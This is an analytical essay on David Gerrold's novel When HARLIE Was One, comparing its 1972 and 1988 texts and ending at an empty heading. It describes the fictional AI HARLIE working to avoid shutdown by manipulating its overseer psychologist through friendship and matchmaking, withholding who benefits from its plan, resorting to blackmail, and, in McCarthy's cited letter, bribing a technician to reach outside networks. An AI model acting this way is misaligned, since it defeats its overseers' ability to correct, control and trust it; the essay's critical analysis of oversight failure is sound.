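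Even if HARLIE could copy itself, it would still need people to build the G.O.D. machine, which it wants more than anything else. The machine is an enormous piece of hardware that doesn't exist yet, and HARLIE can't build it by reprogramming other computers. Building it requires the company's money and engineers, and a psychologist who is willing to argue for it.

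## How does HARLIE persuade its psychologist?

HARLIE persuades Auberson partly by argument and partly by becoming important to him. HARLIE makes some good points in their long conversations about purpose, ethics and love. But Auberson also gains a friend and a romance, and by the time he defends HARLIE to the board, he could hardly say how much of his confidence comes from the arguments.

### The conversations

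The first conversation starts with HARLIE's poetry and ends with HARLIE asking what people are for. In Novotny's account of the 1972 text, the question stuns Auberson.

The question works because Auberson's complaint assumes that a designer decides what a thing is for. He thinks HARLIE is malfunctioning because its designers meant it to be rational. HARLIE applies the same rule to him. If somebody designed people for a purpose, Auberson can't say what it is. If nobody did, people have to choose their own purposes, and HARLIE can ask why it shouldn't choose too. Auberson could have replied that he doesn't need a theory of human existence to see that a machine isn't doing its job, just as a driver doesn't need one to see that a car won't start.

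According to G. M. Gauthier's *Book Review*, the 1988 text raises a similar question near the beginning: must people invent God if they can't prove that he exists? Anyone who has thought about that question will find HARLIE's proposal for a machine called G.O.D. less strange.

Auberson persuades himself that HARLIE is human. In the 1988 text he insists that any body with a rational consciousness in it is a human being, whether it is made of carbon or silicon. HARLIE's survival depends on this claim more than on any other, and HARLIE doesn't have to make it. People usually defend a conclusion harder when they think they reached it alone. A reader's review of the 1988 text on the Goodreads page *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One* quotes a line that could describe the method: "You can't bludgeon people with truth." According to the same line, the best one can do is give them room to discover it.

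HARLIE openly says it has ethics but no morals, a distinction the same Goodreads reader also found in the 1988 text. A line from the 1972 text, "Morality is an artifice--an invention," suggests that morals are rules a society made up and handed down, while ethics are principles a thinker can work out and defend. HARLIE therefore keeps only the rules it has reasoned its way to. This should have worried Auberson more than it apparently did, because he can't hold HARLIE to a rule it never accepted, and HARLIE can always reason its way to a different one. When HARLIE later resorts to blackmail, Auberson objects on moral grounds he can't justify, a kind of objection HARLIE has already said it doesn't recognize.

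About three-quarters of the way through the 1972 text, a conversation about love produces two complementary definitions. The Goodreads reader liked them because they allow a person to fall out of love without concluding that it was never real. Gauthier was less impressed by the 1988 version, in which HARLIE claims to have read virtually every novel and work of philosophy but offers only a handful of definitions, all of which reduce love to a feeling. He expected HARLIE at least to know the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's definition, which is to will another person's good for its own sake.

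Gauthier also noticed that the conversations about love reach no conclusion, although HARLIE speaks so firmly that a careless reader will think they do. Auberson is falling in love at the time, so he probably listens less carefully than most people would.

Auberson also brings HARLIE the company's demand for a profit. HARLIE responds with a plan and does not need to plead for its life, because Auberson is already frightened enough. In the 1988 text, his depression leaves him unable to have sex. In a passage that a Goodreads reader quotes from the 1972 text, HARLIE is looking for a religion that would help people cope with life and let death take care of itself. If HARLIE dreaded being switched off, it would more likely have looked for a religion that dealt with death.

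### Is HARLIE a person?

Auberson's claim about rational consciousness supplies the missing step in the charge of murder that the BookWyrm summary describes. Together they make this argument:

1. HARLIE has a rational consciousness.
2. Anything with a rational consciousness is human, whatever its body consists of.
3. Ending a human life for good in order to save money is murder.
4. Therefore, if the company shuts HARLIE down and sells the parts, it commits murder.

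The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise contains two claims. The claim that HARLIE is rational is easy to accept because HARLIE can reason well enough to write its own programs and design a computer, even if it sometimes prefers not to reason.

Consciousness is harder to establish, because Auberson has only HARLIE's typed words to go on. A man who describes Paris in detail has probably been there, unless he has read every guidebook. HARLIE's designers built it to imitate human thought, and it has absorbed a vast amount of writing by conscious people about being conscious, so it could probably talk convincingly about an inner life whether or not it had one.

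According to Gauthier, the 1988 conversations touch on the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. No conversation could expose a zombie, since by definition it gives all the right answers. The same doubt applies in theory to Annie or Handley, but Auberson has a good reason to dismiss it for them that he doesn't have for HARLIE. They have the same kind of brain as he does, and he knows that his is conscious.

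The poetry is slightly better evidence than the conversation, because nobody asked for it and it goes against what the designers wanted. But it shows that HARLIE is independent, and a machine can be independent without feeling anything. Gauthier counted roughly 637 uses of "know" and related words in the 1988 text and complained that neither HARLIE nor Auberson asks what knowing is. He also thought the book never seriously explored what it means by "sentient". The first premise is plausible, but Auberson treats it as settled.

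The second premise is false as Auberson puts it, because a newborn baby is human but can't reason, and a visitor from another planet might reason very well without being human. The argument needs the word "person" instead of "human". John Locke, the English philosopher, defined a person in 1694 as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. HARLIE could qualify as a person under that definition without anyone calling it human, though a baby would then need protection on some other basis.

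Gauthier would reject the repaired premise as well. He objects that the story assumes a mind like ours can exist apart from a human body. He traces this assumption to substance dualism, the view associated with Descartes that mind and body are two separate things. He counters with Aristotle's view that a living being is one thing with two aspects, matter and form. The form is roughly the organization that makes flesh and bone into a living person. On this view, separating the form from the matter destroys the person. Gauthier thinks a computer as well read as HARLIE should have worked this out, and would then have "blinked out of existence".

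The best reply is that HARLIE has a body. Elzer's plan to sell the parts threatens HARLIE only because its mind can't exist without them, so the plot fits Aristotle's view of the mind better than Descartes's. The novel does assume that the body needn't be human, but this doesn't require dualism.

Functionalism, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, explains how HARLIE persuades its psychologist. It defines a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature protect itself. Anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, just as anything that keeps time in the right way is a clock, whether it is made of brass or plastic. Gauthier sees a contradiction in the book because it leans toward dualism while denying that souls exist. Functionalism removes this contradiction because it does not require a soul.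 Putnam claimed Aristotle as an ally, arguing that both cared more about form than matter.

Aristotle would probably not have gone that far. He pointed out that nobody can make a saw out of wool, and circuits may be just as unsuitable for making a mind. HARLIE also lacks much of what a human body provides. A Goodreads reader of the 1972 text says HARLIE can't experience being in love because it has no sense of touch. Functionalism therefore answers the claim that a machine like HARLIE is impossible, but Auberson can't use it to determine whether this particular machine feels anything.

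The third premise is sound for people, who can't be restarted. If HARLIE's memory survives without power, switching it off and keeping it intact would be more like putting it under an anesthetic, while selling the parts would be like killing it. The argument therefore gives the company a strong reason to keep HARLIE's parts together, a weaker reason to pay for running it every day, and no reason to build the G.O.D. machine, although Auberson ends up supporting all three.

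Auberson also doesn't follow the argument when it is inconvenient. If HARLIE is a person, making it earn its keep is slavery, yet Auberson tells it to show a profit. In his letter in SAILDART, McCarthy proposed avoiding the problem by not building computers with emotional structures that might give them rights. This is good advice for future machines, but it comes too late for HARLIE, which already exists.

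### Influence without argument

HARLIE's other methods don't depend on its being right. They would work about as well for a zombie, or for a computer that meant to harm everyone.

HARLIE often answers a question with another question, which lets it choose the subject. Auberson arrives to diagnose a fault and leaves wondering about the purpose of his species. HARLIE also learns a lot about him from how he tries to answer. In the 1972 text it observes that understanding man requires first understanding "the animal that is the root of man", and Auberson is the person it has the most chance to study. A line in Goodreads' *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One Quotes* compares a computer to "a mystic oracle", which suits HARLIE because people who consult an oracle usually supply much of the meaning themselves.

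Auberson could easily have noticed this, since their conversations are typed and he could have marked every question HARLIE hadn't answered on the printout. He should also have recognized the technique, because therapists use it to keep a patient talking. One Goodreads reviewer complained that Auberson is "a psychologist who does not appear to know any psychology".

Confiding is harder to detect as persuasion. HARLIE worries about its sexual identity, according to Worlds Without End's synopsis, and it explains to Auberson that it has been distorting its own senses. People who hear a confidence generally feel trusted and want to deserve that trust. HARLIE gains a friend this way and risks little, because nothing it confides about its feelings gives Auberson any power over it. It keeps quiet about actions such as its calls to outside computers and its letters to Kroft. Once Auberson found out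 about these, he could have asked himself why a friend who told him so much about its feelings had left them out.

HARLIE also makes itself useful, which is harder to condemn because the company has asked Auberson to prove that it is useful. But HARLIE is useful to Auberson as well as to the company. A product that earns money gives the stockholders a reason to keep HARLIE running. Worlds Without End's synopsis credits HARLIE with making Auberson "more of a human being" and helping him learn how to love, which gives only Auberson a reason to keep it. He could have noticed this personal reason by asking what he would lose if HARLIE were shut down, and then left it out of his assessment.

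McCarthy thought a scheme like this was the most believable way for HARLIE to reach the outside world. In a letter in SAILDART, he argues that engineers can make a computer's connections tamper-proof if they also guard the room, so HARLIE would do better to "bribe or gull a technician" into connecting it to the telephone network. HARLIE could write the technician's love letters, plan his seductions and keep track of what he had told each girlfriend.

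McCarthy's technician would know that he was breaking a rule in return for a favor. He could stop, although HARLIE could then threaten to expose him. Auberson becomes happier and fonder of HARLIE without breaking a rule or making a bargain, so he never has an occasion to refuse.

HARLIE does much the same for Auberson by bringing him together with Annie Stimson. HARLIE makes this so obvious that Auberson notices, but noticing doesn't help him much, because his feelings for Annie are real however they began, and so is his gratitude. HARLIE gets a happier advocate and proof that it understands people well enough to improve their lives, which is more or less what it proposes to do for everyone with the G.O.D. machine.

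Auberson would have done better to ask whose good HARLIE had in mind when it matched him with Annie. If love is only a feeling, the matchmaking succeeded as soon as they felt it, but Aquinas defined love as willing another's good for its own sake, which makes HARLIE's motives matter. HARLIE may well have wanted Auberson to be happy, but it also needed him on its side, and the romance served both aims.

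HARLIE's choice of Annie looks especially suspicious because she is secretary to the chairman, Dorne, and would be a useful friend to have near him. However, she is the only woman in the novel, so HARLIE had nobody else to choose. Novotny doesn't mention her passing on any secrets, and Gerrold may just have wanted a love interest who worked at the company.

### Four jobs and a career

Auberson would be a weak overseer even if HARLIE never tried to influence him, because his roles conflict. He has to look for HARLIE's failures as its evaluator, but he is also its teacher, so those failures are partly his. As its friend he doesn't want to find them, and as its advocate he has to play them down in front of the board. His career also depends on the project. Gauthier describes the bond as that of a father and son, which would usually count as a conflict of interest in an evaluator.

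Auberson's roles as evaluator, advocate and friend conflict when he learns that HARLIE has been reprogramming other companies' computers. An evaluator should tell the directors at once, an advocate would rather they never heard about it, and a friend might warn HARLIE to stop before anyone else noticed. Auberson and Handley are both worried, but in Novotny's summary HARLIE's printed specifications cause the uproar in the company, not a warning from either of them.

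A made-up example shows how little Auberson's support should count. Suppose the directors think there is a 50% chance that HARLIE is trustworthy, and an independent examiner would vouch for 90% of trustworthy machines and 20% of untrustworthy ones. If the examiner vouches for HARLIE, the chance rises to about 82%. Auberson wants HARLIE to live, so he might vouch for it 95% of the time if it is trustworthy and 85% of the time if it isn't. His support alone would raise the chance from 50% to only about 53%.

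A warning from Auberson would be much stronger evidence than his support. On the same figures, it would raise the chance that HARLIE is untrustworthy from 50% to 75%, because he rarely gives one. The directors should have been more interested in his private fears than in anything he said in HARLIE's favor.

The conflict isn't entirely his fault. Somebody had to raise HARLIE, and whoever did would have become attached to it and known it best. The company's mistake was to make the same man its judge. The American Psychological Association's ethics code now tells psychologists to avoid taking on a second role with somebody if it could impair their judgment. Handley couldn't have replaced him as judge, since Handley designed the machine. But the company could have hired a second psychologist to read the printouts and never type to HARLIE. That would have cost little compared with the project,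 and HARLIE would have had no chance to befriend the second psychologist.

### Could HARLIE simply be right?

Auberson's motives don't make his conclusions false. A mother who wants to believe her son is innocent is sometimes right. Terence Eden's *Book Review* of the 1988 text describes Auberson as becoming convinced only gradually that his computer is alive. This is to his credit, because people usually judge a mind through long acquaintance when there is no decisive test. Auberson is exasperated by HARLIE at first, and later frightened and angry, so he is not simply charmed by it.

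It also isn't clear what HARLIE should have done differently. If it is a person, and its owners plan to sell it for parts, it would be strange to blame it for making friends with the one man who might save it. Prisoners do the same with sympathetic guards. Its questions are good, and some of Gerrold's readers still found its ideas about love helpful fifty years later.

Auberson comes to believe that HARLIE is a person and that its plan will save humanity. The ending of the 1972 text doesn't disprove the first belief. If anything, a computer that can manipulate people for so long and understands everyone so well is more likely to have a mind. The second belief turns out to be mistaken, since the G.O.D. machine is useful mainly to HARLIE.

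Auberson's friendship with HARLIE probably led him from believing that it had a right to live to believing that he could trust it. But a person with a right to live can still pursue interests of their own, as Elzer does. One Goodreads reader thought that Auberson never really understands HARLIE and has only "the illusion he is interacting with it on an equal level". Auberson defends HARLIE as a person, but forgets to be as wary of it as he would be of a cleverer person who wanted something.

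Readers can't easily check how good HARLIE's arguments are meant to be. Gauthier repeats the old saying that characters are only as smart as their authors, and HARLIE can't argue better than Gerrold could. A machine with HARLIE's supposed intelligence might have found much better arguments, or much better ways to make bad ones sound good. The friendship and the matchmaking are more convincing in the novel because ordinary people are already capable of them.

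### Annie

We could learn more about HARLIE's influence from the romance if Annie were a better character. Gauthier calls her a "nerd fantasy" that Gerrold wrote for himself, and Eden wished she would do something besides swoon over her lover, even once. Readers of the 1972 text had the same complaint, so the rewrite didn't fix the problem. On Goodreads, one found her relationship with Auberson laughable and would have preferred a love story between Auberson and Handley. Another was tired of science fiction in which every woman is a secretary, and pointed out that her mother was a police officer in the 1970s. But she found the frankness about sex refreshing, and thought Annie gave the book a useful contrast between loving a human body and loving a machine without one.

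A reviewer who felt that Annie "deserved far better" described her as a device for Auberson to realize what love is. If so, HARLIE's matchmaking takes little skill, because Annie exists to adore Auberson and has no doubts or plans of her own that could make the scheme fail. Her role as a device would also mean that the book never considers that HARLIE has manipulated her. HARLIE arranges her life as much as Auberson's, without asking her, and she gets less out of it because she doesn't have his long conversations with the machine.

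Annie's devotion also deprives Auberson of the person most likely to warn him. She isn't on the project and owes HARLIE nothing, except perhaps her relationship with Auberson. In the 1988 text she turns "sheet white" as Auberson tells the board what the G.O.D. machine will do. Gauthier expected her to take him aside afterwards and ask whether he had lost his sense of proportion, but she never does. Eden would have liked to see Annie double-cross Auberson, which she was well placed to do as Dorne's secretary.

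## How does HARLIE win over the board?

HARLIE wins mainly because of Kroft, the scientist it has been writing to in secret. He turns out to be a major shareholder in the company, and he bullies the directors into saying yes. Auberson's speech probably changes few minds. But Kroft needs a proposal to force on the directors, and HARLIE has supplied one, the G.O.D. machine.

### What the G.O.D. machine would do

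Novotny describes the G.O.D. machine as a device that would give HARLIE access to all knowledge. HARLIE could then solve all problems and become "a sort of God to humanity". People would benefit only indirectly, through whatever HARLIE chose to do with the knowledge.

In the 1988 text, the promises are more specific. Gauthier likens the machine to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. The demon knows every particle's position and the forces acting on it, so it can calculate the entire future. By calculating every molecule in the universe, the G.O.D. machine could tell each person, with certainty, what to have for breakfast every day.

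But a perfect prediction of what a man will eat doesn't tell him what he should eat. For that, the machine needs a standard of what is good. Gauthier finds a form of utilitarianism in the book, in which the right action is the one that produces the greatest good for the greatest number, measured by material well-being. HARLIE hints that it agrees with this standard but never fully justifies it.

Prediction is also a problem when people can hear the forecast. If a man always does the opposite of what the machine predicts, it can't correctly tell him what he will eat for breakfast, however much information it has. It could write down the right answer and hide it from him, but then he couldn't use it. The machine would also have to predict its own behavior, since it is made of molecules too.

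Gauthier complains that HARLIE, which has supposedly read everything, never warns Auberson about the paradoxes in Laplace's idea or the well-known objections to utilitarianism. He blames gaps in Gerrold's own reading. A simpler explanation within the story is that HARLIE needs Auberson to be enthusiastic and has no reason to raise objections.

The machine's name refers only to omniscience. Believers usually say that God is also perfectly good, but nothing in the design guarantees goodness or good judgment. HARLIE could have all the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Novotny leaves open whether HARLIE is infallible, but the chaos its proposal causes in the company suggests that it isn't.

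### The specifications

The G.O.D. machine begins with Auberson's suggestion that HARLIE needs to show a profit. HARLIE takes him at his word and has the company's printers produce 180,000 feet of minutely detailed specifications for carrying out the project.

On 11-inch computer paper, this comes to about 196,000 pages. A fast printer of the period, at 1,100 lines a minute, would have taken about eight days to print that many full pages. An engineer who spent two minutes on each page would need more than three years of 40-hour weeks to read them all. There would be less to read if the total includes duplicate copies for the branches, but the directors still couldn't have checked the plan before they voted. They could ask HARLIE to explain it or trust other people who hadn't read all of it.

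The plan also changes what the company would lose by switching HARLIE off. Before the plan, Elzer could compare HARLIE's running costs with the price of its parts. Now the company has a design for a machine that HARLIE is supposed to use, and the design is worth very little if Elzer sells HARLIE. A plan for a better printer or a cheaper computer would have earned money without HARLIE, so the directors could have used it and still switched HARLIE off.

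A made-up example shows how such a plan can defeat an accountant's argument. Suppose HARLIE's parts would sell for $5 million, while the G.O.D. machine would cost $500 million and have a 1% chance of earning $100 billion. The average return is $1 billion, twice the cost, so the plan looks much better than selling the parts, even though it would fail 99 times out of 100. If a cautious director thinks the chance is only 0.1%, the average return falls to $100 million, and the plan loses $400 million on average. HARLIE can bring the average return back to $1 billion by promising ten times as much, and the promise is hard to dispute because nobody can easily say what a machine that solves all problems would be worth.

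The French philosopher Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning in the 17th century to argue for belief in God. If the reward is infinite, even a small chance of it justifies the bet. The usual objection is that anybody can promise an infinite reward, so a promise alone shouldn't count for much. The directors had particular reason to doubt HARLIE's promise, because the computer would be sold for parts if they turned it down.

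HARLIE and the company would also benefit at different times. HARLIE gets some of what it wants as soon as the board approves the project, since the company then has to keep it running. The company gets nothing until the machine works, which could take many years. The directors could have reduced this risk by paying for one small section of the machine and testing it before paying for the next, but Novotny mentions no such compromise.

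In Worlds Without End's synopsis, HARLIE has a looser assignment, to do "something worthwhile". The G.O.D. machine meets this demand better than the demand for a profit. A machine that cured diseases would be worthwhile even if it bankrupted the company and the stockholders lost their money.

### The meeting

Auberson goes into the meeting sure that HARLIE is doomed. In the 1988 text, he nevertheless tells the directors that HARLIE and the G.O.D. machine will solve all the world's problems, with answers that are absolutely certain. He says that Elzer doesn't rely on God to manage his business from day to day, but that G.O.D. will manage it for him. This is an odd way to win over a director, because managing the business is part of Elzer's job.

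Elzer again objects on economic grounds. The directors couldn't test the G.O.D. machine before it existed, but they could have tested HARLIE. They could have asked it to forecast the next quarter's sales at each branch, sealed the answer and compared it with the actual sales three months later. A bad forecast would have been a reason not to let HARLIE run the world.

In Novotny's account, Kroft settles the matter once his shareholding comes out. Novotny doesn't say what Kroft threatens the board with, but in most companies the shareholders elect the directors, so a shareholder with enough votes can threaten to replace them. Dorne and Elzer may have cared more about keeping their seats than about HARLIE.

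Kroft also undermines Elzer's best argument. Elzer wants to sell HARLIE to recover some of the stockholders' money, but Kroft, one of the largest stockholders, wants the company to spend more. The smaller stockholders might well prefer Elzer's plan, but no one with Kroft's influence is there to speak for them.

The directors had good reason to distrust Kroft's judgment. His hyper-state process made HARLIE possible, and the G.O.D. machine would probably use it on a much larger scale. If so, he would be voting for a project that showcased his own invention. He had also been corresponding privately with the computer whose proposal he was supporting. Novotny doesn't say whether the directors knew about the letters, but if they did, they should have asked to read them.

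Gauthier credits the victory to Auberson and doesn't mention Kroft. He was reviewing the 1988 text, while Novotny uses the 1972 version of HARLIE's name, so Gerrold may have changed the scene between editions. The two accounts could also describe the same scene, with Auberson making the case and Kroft making sure it wins.

### The blackmail

HARLIE also resorts to blackmail in the 1988 text. Eden calls a computer that can reason and blackmail "the stuff of nightmares", and Gauthier reports that Auberson is angry about it. Neither names the victim or the secret. The directors seem the most likely victims because HARLIE needs their votes, and it could have found material on them through its calls to other computers. But this is a guess, and HARLIE may have threatened somebody outside the company. Novotny's summary doesn't mention blackmail.

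Auberson's anger is easier to explain. Gauthier thinks Auberson senses that HARLIE has chosen power over the love between them. HARLIE's threat may be aimed at somebody else, but it shows Auberson how HARLIE treats people who stand in its way. He may also feel foolish, because he has been trying to prove that HARLIE deserves to live and HARLIE evidently didn't trust him to succeed.

Auberson gives no reasons for his objection, which Gauthier calls "an irrational axiomatic moral compunction". This isn't entirely Auberson's fault, because it is surprisingly hard to explain why blackmail is wrong. It is usually legal either to reveal an embarrassing fact about somebody or to ask him for a favor, and lawyers have long wondered why combining the two should be a crime.

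The American legal scholar James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with something that belongs to other people. Suppose HARLIE discovered that a director had been stealing from the company. The stockholders would have a right to know, and they could use the information to get their money back. If HARLIE kept quiet in exchange for the director's vote, it would be trading the stockholders' claim for its own survival. Auberson could have made this argument without appealing to morals HARLIE rejects.

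HARLIE could reply with the same argument that Auberson uses on the board: if the G.O.D. machine will help billions of people, that benefit outweighs the harm to one frightened man. By the standard of the greatest good for the greatest number, this is a strong reply, as long as HARLIE is right about the benefits. It is also a good reason to fear the G.O.D. machine, because the same reasoning could justify harming anyone.

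### How much did the argument matter?

Without Kroft, HARLIE's campaign would probably have lost, at least in Novotny's account. Dorne and Elzer had made up their minds, and Auberson expected to fail. He knew both the directors and the proposal, so he was probably a good judge of how persuasive his own case would be.

Auberson's speech mattered less than Kroft's threat to the directors, which Kroft could have made without it. But the speech let the directors record in the minutes that they had approved a plan to solve the world's problems, which was less embarrassing than recording that a shareholder had bullied them. The speech may have done more in the 1988 text, where Gauthier gives Auberson the credit.

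The specifications were necessary in either case. Kroft couldn't have forced the board to accept a proposal that didn't exist, and a vague promise to make money someday would have been easy to approve and then forget. But the specifications worked largely because they were so long and detailed that few people could have judged whether they were right. The uproar may also have helped, because once every branch had heard of the project, Dorne and Elzer could no longer get rid of HARLIE quietly.

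The blackmail's effect on the board's decision depends on who the victim was. If HARLIE blackmailed a director, HARLIE may have secured a vote before Auberson spoke. If the victim was an outsider, the board might have made the same decision without the blackmail.

Whether HARLIE planned Kroft's part in advance is less certain. HARLIE had an innocent reason to write to him, since he knew more than anyone else about the process that made it self-aware. But Novotny says HARLIE "has been pulling the strings all along", and HARLIE could get into other companies' computers, so it could probably find out who owned shares in its own company. If it knew about Kroft's shares when it first wrote to him, the board's decision was largely settled before the meeting began, and even the directors other than Dorne and Elzer, who had never intended to give an honest verdict, could no longer reach one.

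### What Auberson finds out

After the meeting, Auberson learns that the G.O.D. machine won't quite be the salvation he imagined. According to Novotny, it will be useful mainly to HARLIE.

This shouldn't have been a complete surprise, because from the start the machine was supposed to give knowledge to HARLIE, which would then solve problems for everybody else. The machine therefore mainly benefits HARLIE, which gets all the knowledge and a reason for the company to keep it switched on. Humanity gets only as much as HARLIE passes on and people can understand.

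HARLIE lied if it said something it believed was false in order to make somebody believe it. But it could have misled Auberson without lying, by telling him only true things and letting him draw the wrong conclusion.

Novotny attributes the idea of salvation to Auberson, not to HARLIE. In the 1988 text, too, Auberson makes the most extravagant promises and HARLIE only hints that it agrees. This looks more like withholding than lying. HARLIE's claim that it wants to serve humanity is closer to a lie, but HARLIE may have believed it. It could have wanted to help people and still have designed a machine that helped itself more.

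HARLIE supplied 180,000 feet of printouts but didn't mention who would benefit. It can't claim that it forgot, because it understood the machine well enough to foresee its own isolation, and it knew that Auberson was about to vouch for the project in front of the board. The law often treats a half-truth as fraud when a seller volunteers some of the facts and leaves out one that would change the buyer's mind.

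A careful engineer might even have seen from the specifications that only HARLIE could make full use of the machine. If so, HARLIE could truthfully say that it had told the company everything. This would be a poor defense, because HARLIE would have known that nobody could read all the specifications in time.

### Benefactor or ruler?

In the friendlier reading of the ending, HARLIE is a benefactor that outwits short-sighted owners. They were going to scrap the most remarkable machine in the world to recover a little money, and HARLIE saved itself by offering them something better. Novotny says HARLIE "has lived up to his own creation as an independent, problem-solving intelligence". Eden also sides against the company, finding its attempts to obstruct HARLIE as nightmarish as the blackmail.

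Gerrold seems to favor this reading. According to Gauthier, he presents HARLIE's rise as a triumph and repeatedly reassures readers that it will never be more than humanity's servant. HARLIE also reappears in Gerrold's later Starwolf novels, according to BookWyrm, but this is fairly weak evidence because writers also bring back villains they enjoy.

Gauthier accepts that HARLIE may mean well but thinks the result is a disaster. He calls the machine an "artificial despot" and says it would kill mankind with overprotection. HARLIE would decide what people need and how to provide it, leaving them comfortable but with no decisions to make. He considers this an original version of *Frankenstein*, which the novel mentions several times, because the creature destroys its makers by looking after them.

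Gauthier also mentions *The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a computer that takes over the world and rules by threatening to use the nuclear missiles it controls. HARLIE needs only the votes of one company's board, and it gets them. People might find it harder to rebel against HARLIE, because a machine that makes their lives easier gives them less reason to.

He blames a flaw in modern liberalism, which he thinks mistakes liberty for liberation from every restraint, treats it as the highest good, and puts the individual will in the place of God. If the best life is one in which people get what they want, it is hard to refuse a machine that could give everyone more of what they want. People would lose the habit of choosing, but the theory gives no reason to value that habit.

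This is a fair criticism of Auberson's speech but less fair to liberalism. Gauthier associates the G.O.D. machine with the English philosopher John Stuart Mill because Mill was a utilitarian. But Mill also argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him to do something. He thought people developed their abilities by choosing for themselves, even when they chose badly. He would probably have welcomed the machine's advice about breakfast but objected to being forced to follow it.

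The last scenes count against reading HARLIE as a benefactor. A benefactor can keep secrets from the people it helps, but HARLIE hides the fact that they will get less than Auberson promised. HARLIE outwitted its short-sighted owners, but it also outwitted Auberson, who was on its side and had asked only that it live. It could have told him the truth and let him decide whether to make the speech.

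They also count against part of Gauthier's reading. Most of his evidence for a despot that manages everyone's life comes from what Auberson tells the board, and in Novotny's account Auberson turns out to be wrong about the machine. If the machine is useful mainly to HARLIE, HARLIE may have little interest in managing people's daily lives. HARLIE also expects to end up remote from people, so it might be less like a ruler than like a brilliant but distant friend.

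A stronger objection, which Gauthier doesn't raise, is to how the decision was made. The directors of one company, under pressure from one shareholder, decided to create something like a god, and the machine that would become that god had recommended it. Nobody consulted the rest of humanity, which would be a serious wrong even if HARLIE turned out to be kind. HARLIE would also keep the power to choose which problems to solve, and people would have no obvious way to take that power back.

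Elzer had better reasons to be suspicious than Gauthier allows. Gauthier says he was right to be suspicious, but "for all the wrong reasons". Elzer objected that the company would pay for HARLIE and get too little in return, and the company has now agreed to build an enormous machine that is useful mainly to HARLIE. He was thinking of stockholders, not mankind, but he was asking who would benefit, and Auberson should have asked the same question.

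Auberson wonders whether humanity needs a "new game". People will have to find something else to do with their lives if HARLIE solves all their problems, or get used to no longer being the cleverest minds on Earth if it loses interest in them. Either way, they still can't answer the question HARLIE asked Auberson near the beginning about what human existence is for.

Gauthier found this response much too calm. A few pages earlier, Auberson was in despair because HARLIE might die, and now he shrugs, although he is about to lose it in another way. He may be relieved that HARLIE will live, as a father might be when a son he nearly lost moves abroad. But a psychologist who has just learned that his patient was managing him from the start should be more upset.

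The 2019 blog review is more favorable. The reviewer enjoyed the ending and thought it might annoy both religious and anti-religious readers, which he called "a curious feat". Believers might object that people can't build God out of computer parts, while atheists might dislike that the characters make a God after so much argument about whether one exists.

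## What did the 1988 revision change?

The revision changed the wording and the technology much more than the story. Gerrold rewrote a lot of the dialogue, changed what HARLIE's name stands for and dropped the VIRUS program. HARLIE still faces shutdown and gets the board to approve the G.O.D. machine.

Bantam's Spectra line published *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One (Release 2.0)* in July 1988 as a $3.95 paperback, according to Author Wars' *When HARLIE Was One (Release 2.0)*. BenBella Books, which reissued it as an e-book in January 2014, calls it an "expanded edition". The Bantam paperback had 287 numbered pages and the 1972 Ballantine paperback had 279, so it can't have expanded much. Eden's *Book Review* mentions transcription errors in the e-book that made it look in places like a bad bootleg scan.

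### Why Gerrold rewrote it

Derek, a member of a mailing list for collectors of old computers, recalled that Gerrold's remarks in Release 2.0 described the first version as flawed and out of date. Gerrold was apparently so insistent that readers should skip the original that Derek compared him to a software company.

Gauthier found the same advice in the preface to the reissue, where Gerrold also says he rewrote much of the dialogue. The advice predates the reissue, since Derek was answering a message from February 1999.

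Reading an old novel does no harm, unlike using an old software release, which may have faults that somebody could exploit, and some readers became more curious about the original. Eden said the revised version made him "hungry to read the unexpurgated original". Ward Griffiths, whose message Derek was answering, had read the book-club edition in the early 1970s and wanted to find another copy. Gauthier followed Gerrold's advice and read only the new text, so his remark that its philosophical rigor "doesn't seem to have improved much" isn't based on a comparison.

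There was probably also a commercial reason. SF Encyclopedia's *Gerrold, David* shows that he revised several of his books in the 1980s. In 1989, Bantam published new versions of the first two War Against the Chtorr novels, which Pocket Books had originally published. HARLIE had also come to Bantam from another publisher. A publisher that takes over an old book can sell it more easily if the text is new, and most authors would be glad to fix their early work. Gerrold was 28 when the novel came out and 44 when he revised it.

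He also had McCarthy's 1976 criticisms of HARLIE's hardware and telephone connections to draw on.

### The two versions side by side

| | 1972 text | 1988 text |
|---|---|---|
| HARLIE's name | Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents | Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine |
| Outside connections | HARLIE telephones other computers and reprograms them | HARLIE reaches information around the world |
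| VIRUS program | A character describes it at length | Omitted |
| Conversations | Human purpose, morality, love | The same subjects, with newer cultural references |
| Threat of shutdown | Elzer wants to sell the parts | Elzer objects to the cost and asks whether HARLIE is sane |
| Board meeting | Kroft bullies the directors | Auberson makes a rapturous speech and wins |
| Blackmail | None reported | HARLIE uses it, and Auberson is angry |
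| Ending | The G.O.D. machine is useful mainly to HARLIE | The G.O.D. machine will isolate HARLIE from people |

Only the new name and the missing VIRUS program are certain differences. The rows on the board meeting, the blackmail and the ending may exaggerate the changes, because they compare two accounts written for different purposes. Novotny tells the whole plot in about 500 words, so he had to leave out a lot, and Gauthier mostly argues with the book's philosophy. Kroft may well bully the directors in 1988 too, and HARLIE may have blackmailed somebody in 1972.

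Auberson's closing remark about a "new game" is in both versions, since Novotny and Gauthier both report it.

One of HARLIE's best lines also seems to have survived. The first *Galaxy* story, in 1969, ended with HARLIE asking what a programmer is for. *Foundational Cyberpunk* (Walters, 2005), a reader's review that discusses Release 2.0, quotes a much shorter exchange that makes the same point. A scientist tells HARLIE, "You're supposed to think!" and HARLIE replies, "What are you supposed to do?" Walters was a computer scientist who worked with early networks in the 1970s, so she may have remembered the line from the first version.

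### The new name

The new name drops the misleading word "robot", and "engine" brings the name closer to the AI jargon of the 1980s, when programmers called the reasoning part of an expert system its "inference engine". (An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists.)

"Lethetic" isn't a standard English word, and Gerrold seems to have made it up. It probably comes from Lethe, the river in the Greek underworld whose water made the dead forget their lives. A "lethetic engine" would then be a forgetting engine, which doesn't fit a computer that claims to have read practically everything. The Greek root can also mean escaping notice, which suits HARLIE better, because it writes secret letters and doesn't mention who will benefit from its plan. Gerrold may also have just needed an impressive adjective for the L in HARLIE.

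### The missing VIRUS program

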